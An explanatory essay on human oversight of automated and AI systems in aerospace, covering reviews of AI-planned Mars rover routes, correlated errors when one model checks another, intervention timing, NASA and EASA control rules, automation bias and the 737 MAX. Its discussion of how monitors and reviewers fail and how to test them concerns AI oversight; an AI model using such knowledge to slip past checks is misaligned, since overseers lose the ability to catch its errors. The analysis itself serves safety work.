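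Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one plan out of 100 and reviewers catch 95% of these mistakes. One plan in 2,000 then goes ahead with a serious mistake. If the team doubles its output and the hurried reviewers catch only 80%, the rate rises to one in 500, and the team lets through eight times as many bad plans each year.

JPL has reason to worry about reviewers' time. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left Perseverance's robotic operations team, which Maimone and colleagues describe as a 53.2% reduction. Because of budget cuts, JPL replaced only 40% of them. Staff shortages also delayed tests of new driving software. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect Claude to halve the time needed to plan a route, which would help a short-staffed team and could leave more time for review. But an engineer can approve a finished route without thinking about each rock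 along it, as a planner drawing the route must. Some of the time saved may be time that engineers used to spend noticing hazards.

Unlike a human reviewer, a second AI doesn't get tired, but it can make the same mistakes as the first. Tan cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, who found that errors were substantially correlated across more than 350 language models. The correlation was high among the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Grosvenor and colleagues make a similar criticism of systems in which one model judges another's work, though their company sells an alternative. A second model can still catch slips, but agreement between two models is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements.

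### Measurements from engineering work

Recent trials support checking by conventional programs more than checking by people. In 2026 Tan tried AI on the structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing, after dividing the work into 17 units. A model wrote a program that generated the part's shape, and the result passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Conventional software then calculated the stresses. The values looked good, but the calculation had not passed a preset test of whether dividing the part more finely would change the answer, so Tan referred the results to an engineer instead of accepting them. Tan ran the trial, which covered only one part, so it illustrates the method but gives no error rate.

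Grosvenor and colleagues report larger numbers for simulations of airflow around aircraft shapes that were new to their system. Across 100 cases with one attempt each, 74% of the simulations converged, meaning the calculation settled on a stable answer, compared with under 1% before. Their system also raised the success rate from 55% to 75% for operating a program that displays simulation results.

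A tool that fails a quarter of the time can still be useful if a computer can easily detect the failures. It is easy to detect that a simulation has not converged, but harder to detect that one has converged with the wrong air speed. The 74% figure does not show how many simulations had this second problem.

Even a low error rate becomes a problem when a task has many steps. If a model placed each ten-metre segment of a route correctly 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would plan all 25 segments of a 246-metre drive without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Claude's error rate in planning Mars routes is unknown because JPL has not published how many changes its engineers made.

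### What would settle it

None of these trials measured how many of an AI's mistakes reviewers miss, and the argument for output checks depends on that number. Projects could measure it by planting known errors in plans, code or requirements without telling reviewers which errors were planted. A reviewer would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row to show a catch rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The errors should resemble the AI's real ones and be rare enough that reviewers do not start looking for them. Repeating the test after a year of routine use would show whether reviewers had begun to defer to the AI.

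JPL could also give a model the data that planners had before past drives and compare its routes with theirs. The most useful tests would be the slopes that surprised the planners. However, this comparison can't show what would have happened on a route that the rover never drove. JPL could compare actual results by trying both kinds of planning on Mars, but this would be slow. It would need roughly 430 drives of each kind to tell a 5% rate of failed drives from a 10% rate.

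There would be little reason to demand assurance of the model itself for work like route planning if reviewers kept catching nearly all the planted errors and the checks did not fail in the same cases as the model. If the reviewers' catch rate fell as they came to trust the model, a project would have to give them less to review, replace some of their work with conventional checks, or gather evidence about the model itself.

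## When people must be able to intervene, and when they cannot

An engineer can take an afternoon to check a rover's route before sending it to Mars. Once a vehicle is moving, the person overseeing it has much less time, and sometimes none. In Topic 8.25, NASA advises projects to choose and document one of three modes of oversight. They differ in who can act and how quickly that person must do so:

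- In the loop: the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. The person has as long as the vehicle can safely wait.
- On the loop: the system acts by itself, but a person can stop it if they act before it does harm.
- Out of the loop: the system acts and nobody can stop it in time. People can only set limits beforehand and review the results afterwards.

On-the-loop oversight works only if

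*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(signal) + *t*(respond) < *t*(harm)

The terms on the left are the times needed for a person to notice the problem and decide what to do, for signals to travel both ways, and for the vehicle to respond. If they add up to more than the time until harm occurs, the person is out of the loop, even if their job is to supervise. One flight can combine all three modes because designers automate particular tasks rather than the whole aircraft, as the FAA points out in its framework for aircraft automation.

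### Three cases

An airliner on final approach descends at about 3.7 metres a second. If its automatic landing system begins to steer wrongly 30 metres above the runway, the aircraft reaches the ground in about eight seconds. A pilot who takes four seconds to react has about 15 metres left to stop the descent.

Radio signals take about 1.3 seconds to travel each way between Earth and the Moon, and relay satellites and data processing add more delay. Even without that extra delay, if a controller on Earth needs three seconds to recognise a boulder and order an abort, the order reaches a lunar lander 5.6 seconds after its camera took the picture. A lander descending at two metres a second has dropped 11 metres by then, so the controller cannot help with a hazard that first becomes visible below that height. The delay matters much less for a rover moving at ten centimetres a second, which would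 travel about half a metre in that time. Soviet drivers steered a rover on the Moon from Earth in 1970.

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. When Perseverance landed, the delay was 11 minutes and the descent took about seven, so the rover had been on the ground for about four minutes when Earth received the signal that it had entered the atmosphere. A command sent at that moment would have arrived about 15 minutes after touchdown.

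### NASA's rules for crewed spacecraft

NASA's requirements for crew control come from its human-rating directive, NPR 8705.2. NASA (2023) moved the technical ones, unchanged, into a standard, *NASA Technical Requirements for Human-Rating*. The crew must be able to monitor and control the spacecraft where this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. They must also be able to override high-level automation, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe.

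The rule on steering is stricter. The crew must be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and direction manually, except during about the first 100,000 feet of a launch from Earth, when the forces on the rocket leave little choice of path. At a minimum, they must be able to bypass the automated guidance and command the flight control system directly. Letting them choose among options from the guidance system, such as three lunar landing sites proposed by a neural network, would not satisfy the rule.

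NASA notes that manual control also depends on displays, instruments or windows that show the crew what is happening. If a lander used the same neural network to interpret camera images for its automatic guidance and to mark safe ground on the crew's display, an error in the network could misdirect the guidance and mislead the crew.

The standard also requires the spacecraft to tolerate at least one accidental action by a crew member or ground controller without a catastrophe, even after a part of the system has failed. During launch, the spacecraft must start an abort automatically when it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, because a person might react too slowly. The crew and ground controllers must also be able to start an abort, since they may have information that the automatic system lacks.

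Crewed spacecraft must also perform vital functions without help from Earth. In its software handbook, NASA tells developers to consider that the crew may be absent or incapacitated. NASA therefore wants automation that can keep the crew alive without their help, while still letting them take over.

### The dispute over the Moon landers

SpaceX and Blue Origin are building landers to carry astronauts to the Moon for NASA's Artemis programme. The NASA inspector general's audit *Examining the Commercial Lander Services Powering NASA's Return to the Moon*, published on 10 March 2026, describes a manual control requirement under which the crew must be able to override automated systems during descent. It reports that NASA and SpaceX disagree about whether the company's Starship lander meets the intent of this requirement.

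According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026), the auditors found that NASA's own tracking of the risk showed a "worsening trend". They warned that if NASA and SpaceX did not agree on a solution before the critical design review, automation might become the only way to land, or SpaceX might have to make late and disruptive design changes. They thought this made SpaceX more likely to ask for a waiver. Blue Origin had not yet made its main decisions on manual control.

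NASA has granted such a waiver before, for SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule, which carries crews to the International Space Station. But SpaceX had flown a cargo version of Dragon for years before carrying astronauts on Crew Dragon, and it will not have that experience with the Starship lander. The auditors recommended that NASA review the Dragon waiver for lessons, and NASA agreed.

Tribou's *NASA audit raises concerns about astronaut safety* contrasts Dragon, which has always docked automatically, with Boeing's Starliner, whose crew used manual control to cope with failed thrusters in 2024. The Starliner flight shows that an override can be useful, though a crewed spacecraft like Dragon can fly many missions without needing one to dock.

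The auditors also pointed out that astronauts used manual control on every Apollo landing, according to ISS Tracker's *Report criticizes delays in Artemis lunar lander development*. The computer still did part of the flying, and Eppler's (2023) study of the landings lists the idea that the crew did it all among common misconceptions. In the last part of the descent, the commander tilted the lander with a hand controller and set its rate of descent with a switch, while the computer fired the thrusters and adjusted the engine. This level of manual control is close to the minimum NASA now requires.

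Artemis crews may need to change course, as Neil Armstrong did when he flew Apollo 11 past a field of boulders. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* reports slopes of up to 20 degrees near the lunar south pole, while NASA limits the landers' tilt to 8 degrees. But fuel limits how long a crew can hover while choosing another spot.

The audit supports the fairly narrow conclusion that NASA had left an important safety question open until late in the design. The published findings do not show that Starship's automation is unsafe or contains learned components, and they include no estimate of how many crews manual control would save. The dispute may also have changed since March, because NASA and both companies have simplified the landers and altered how they will operate. Each company must land an uncrewed version first, so the automation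 has to work whatever NASA decides about the crew's controls.

### EASA's levels as a scale of human control

EASA classifies AI by how it shares work with people. EASA gives the following levels, and its descriptions imply the duties in the last column:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Nothing directly |
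| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | Judge the advice and make the decision |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while working with a person | Watch the system and override it when necessary |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Supervise from a distance, or only prepare and review |

Level 1 roughly corresponds to having a person in the loop, Level 2 to having a person on the loop, and much of Level 3 to having a person out of the loop. But the levels describe how work is divided between the person and the system, not how much time the person has to intervene. If a Level 2 system gives its supervisor only two seconds to react, the supervisor is effectively out of the loop.

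EASA partly deals with this by asking for a clear and workable human role, with suitable training, alerts, and means of override and recovery. It suggests that regulators ask whether the role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Experiments on how people supervise automation suggest that the role is often unrealistic.

### How well people supervise automation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for other information. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half had a computer that alerted them to events and recommended actions. Everyone also had gauges that were always correct, and the researchers told them so. When the computer failed to alert students to an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working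 from the gauges alone. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. The 25 airline pilots missed about 55% of the automation's failures. When a false message reported an engine fire, they shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered seeing signs of fire that had not been there.

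Adding a second person may not solve the problem. In another student experiment, in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events and follow bad advice. Training about automation bias made students less likely to follow bad advice, but no less likely to miss events. These experiments used simple aids, and the students had little practice, so the percentages would not carry over to a modern cockpit. But they show that people can have the right information in front of them and still fail as a safeguard.

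NASA recommends measuring how well oversight works, for example by recording how often people override the AI and how long they spend on the task. The override rate is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose 20 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and its supervisor overrides 20. The rate is 2% whether the supervisor caught every mistake or rejected 20 good recommendations. To learn which overrides were right, the project team can plant errors among the recommendations, as it can when testing reviewers of AI-drafted plans.

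### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, involved conventional software that the pilots could nominally override. The software, MCAS, moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. It used one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and it could act repeatedly.

Boeing had rated an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software in normal flight as a major failure, not a catastrophic one, partly because it expected pilots to respond quickly. In 2020 a US House committee reported that safety guidelines were based on pilots responding within four seconds. In a simulator test years before the two 737 MAX crashes, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic.

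The airline pilots were in a worse position than the test pilot. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the faulty sensor set off several confusing warnings at once. On the first flight, the crew countered the software more than 20 times before they lost control. On the second, the crew switched off the motor that moved the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand.

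Oversight on the ground had failed too. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees, and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not know how much of the flight MCAS could affect.

Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors and acts only once for each event. It also cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up with the control column. The last change matters especially for learned systems, because it gives pilots time to work out what is wrong even if the software makes a mistake nobody predicted.

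### Reduced crews

Pilots' associations, including the Air Line Pilots Association in the United States and the European Cockpit Association, oppose flying airliners with fewer than two pilots. They argue that a second pilot catches mistakes, shares the work in an emergency and can land the aircraft if the other falls ill. They also object to opaque systems, because a pilot who doesn't know the basis for a recommendation has little reason to accept or reject it. The flight before the first 737 MAX crash supports their case. The same aircraft had the same fault, but a third pilot happened to be riding in the cockpit, and the crew cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely.

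Developers of automation reply that people cause many accidents. An industry report carried by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, argues that the accident rate for small aircraft has stayed fairly flat despite more training and better design and maintenance, and that automation may lower it. On this view, the aircraft should be judged by how safely it flies. In a paper covered by AVweb's *ASTM Publishes White Paper On UAS Airworthiness Standards*, ASTM requires safe performance "whether by a human or by automated systems".

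Accident statistics understate what pilots contribute because they leave out the accidents that pilots prevent. In 2019, Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA compared accidents blamed on human error with equipment malfunctions that pilots handled, over ten years of airline flights. Reports blame human error for up to 80% of accidents, which would be about 310 in that period. Pilots deal with malfunctions on roughly 20% of flights, or about 49 million times over the decade, which is about 157,000 for every accident blamed on human error. Most of those malfunctions would not have caused a crash, and automation could have handled some of them, so the ratio exaggerates the pilots' advantage. It is still a good reason not to assume that removing pilots would prevent 80% of accidents.

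In its early AI road map, EASA foresaw the possibility of single-pilot airliners by 2030 and fully autonomous ones by 2035, according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*. EASA has also studied a smaller step, in which one pilot flies during the cruise while the other rests. For that study, researchers led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre identified the hazards of the arrangement and assessed whether safeguards could make it as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

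A study concluded in 2025 that nobody could show, with current cockpits, that it is safe for one pilot to fly alone while the other rests. The unsolved problems included the flying pilot falling asleep or becoming incapacitated, the loss of cross-checking, and toilet breaks. A resting pilot woken in an emergency may also be groggy for several minutes. The study did not measure a higher accident rate, but aviation's rules require the companies proposing the change to show that it is safe.

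US rules require a similar judgement about each aircraft. The criteria for setting the minimum crew, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, include the effort needed to diagnose malfunctions, the degree of automation after a failure, and duties that take a crew member away from their station. More automation can therefore justify a smaller crew, but only if it still helps after a failure.

Some developers want one person to oversee many aircraft. ASTM suggests that this person could do so safely, handling only what the automation cannot. Suppose a supervisor has 20 aircraft, and each needs five minutes of help once every ten hours. If these needs arise independently, about one in seven will come while the supervisor is already helping another aircraft. A storm or a shared software fault could leave all 20 needing help at once, so each aircraft would need a safe way to wait.

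### When an override makes a landing safer

Giving people an override adds a risk as well as a safeguard, because they may take over from automation that is working properly. Suppose a crew can save 60% of the landings that the automation would get wrong. They also take over needlessly in 2% of good landings, and 10% of those takeovers end in a crash. For 10,000 landings, the results would be:

| Automation's failure rate | Crashes without an override | Crashes with an override |
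|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 500 | 219 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 24 |

The override prevents more than half of the crashes when the automation is poor, but more than doubles them when it is very good. In general it helps if

*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *c*

where *p* is the automation's failure rate, *r* is the share of failures the crew can save, *f* is the rate of needless takeovers and *c* is the chance that one ends in a crash. With these invented numbers, the override helps if the automation fails more than about once in 300 landings.

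Engineers would need about 900 successful landings in a row to show with 95% confidence that a lander fails less than once in 300 landings. A new lunar lander will have made one or two. This is a strong argument for manual control on the first Artemis landings, even for someone who expects automation to be better in the end. It also explains why a long record of cargo flights made Crew Dragon's waiver easier to defend.

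The argument depends on the crew staying in practice, because a pilot who seldom flies by hand will correct fewer bad landings and will more often intervene in a way that spoils a good one. Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA worried that people would lose their skills if AI took over their tasks, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA releases research survey on AI ethics in aviation*.

### Exploration beyond human control

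Mission scientists want autonomy for a different reason. The programme for the October 2026 KISS short course included a talk by James Keane of JPL on long drives across the Moon, missions with little power or data capacity, teams of robots, and whether autonomy is essential.

Some missions clearly need to act without waiting for people. Suppose a lander on one of Jupiter's icy moons can survive for 20 days, and scientists need a day to receive its data, agree on the next step and send instructions. They could make only about 20 decisions. If a plume of vapour erupted for an hour, it would be over before they could ask for a closer look. A longer-lived mission could often do the same science more slowly with people making the decisions, as the early Mars rovers did. Even a spacecraft that acts on its own does not necessarily need machine learning, as Perseverance's hand-written software shows.

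When nobody can intervene, engineers have to make the important decisions in advance. They can limit what the system may do, for example by marking areas a rover must not enter or by adding a monitor that overrides dangerous commands. These limits represent human judgement, but they protect only against dangers that someone anticipated or that a general rule happens to cover.

Spacecraft also have a safe mode, in which they stop most activities, keep their power and temperature stable, and wait for instructions. NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. A message and its reply took about nine hours, but controllers restored normal operations in time. The probe could not turn back to repeat the flyby, so engineers had programmed it to recover from a fault during that period and rejoin its schedule without waiting for instructions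 from Earth.

Staged release lets people reduce their control as evidence builds up. A rover might first propose routes for approval, then drive them while someone watches, and finally drive while out of contact. The project should decide beforehand what record would justify each step, and count drives that needed human intervention as failures. If people had to intervene in 10 of 300 completed drives, the system's record is 290 successes.

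Reviewing a failure afterwards can prevent a repeat, even though it is too late to save the vehicle. NASA requires crewed systems to provide data on their condition for investigating problems during and after a mission, but lets each programme decide whether to carry a recorder that would survive a crash. For a learned component, investigators would also need the exact version of the model and the inputs it received. An uncrewed lander should transmit as much of this as it can during the descent, since a crash may leave nothing to examine.

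### Who answers for a decision at Level 3

Aviation law makes the pilot in command responsible for a flight, but at Level 3 there may be no pilot. EASA tells regulators to ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but has not given a general answer. It has also listed how to certify such automation among the issues it still has to address.

The FAA's view is that when automation takes over a task, responsibility for it passes to the designer. This is a good start, but a designer cannot control how an airline uses the product. It would be reasonable to hold the manufacturer responsible for how the system behaves in its approved conditions, and the operator for maintaining the system and keeping it within those conditions. The regulator would answer for its decision to approve the system. A remote supervisor should answer only for problems they had the time, information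 and means to deal with. Otherwise, companies could put someone nominally in charge mainly to take the blame.

Responsibility is clearer in spaceflight. SpaceX and Blue Origin must meet the requirements for their landers, but NASA's Office of Inspector General holds NASA ultimately responsible for the crew's safety. If NASA waives manual control, the officials who accept the risk will be answerable for that choice, regardless of how the software reaches its decisions.

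### Measuring what people add

Much of the disagreement about overrides is over quantities that simulators can measure. NASA could have astronauts supervise simulated lunar landings with occasional planted failures. If crews saved about 60 of 100 landings with failures, the estimated save rate would be accurate to within about 10 percentage points. With about 3,000 normal landings, NASA could measure a 2% rate of needless takeovers to within half a percentage point. At ten minutes each, the normal landings would take about 500 hours, which is feasible for a programme of this size.

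Airlines and regulators could run similar trials with one pilot and with two, including some in which a pilot stops responding. The main weakness is that people in an experiment expect failures. One failure in every 31 landings is also far more than a crew would meet in service, so the trials would probably overstate how well people supervise automation. Researchers could estimate by how much if they made failures rarer for some crews and compared the results. If one pilot with better automation still did as well as two pilots, the associations would have a much weaker case on safety. If single pilots did worse mainly when the automation gave no warning, adding more of the same automation would not make up for the missing pilot.
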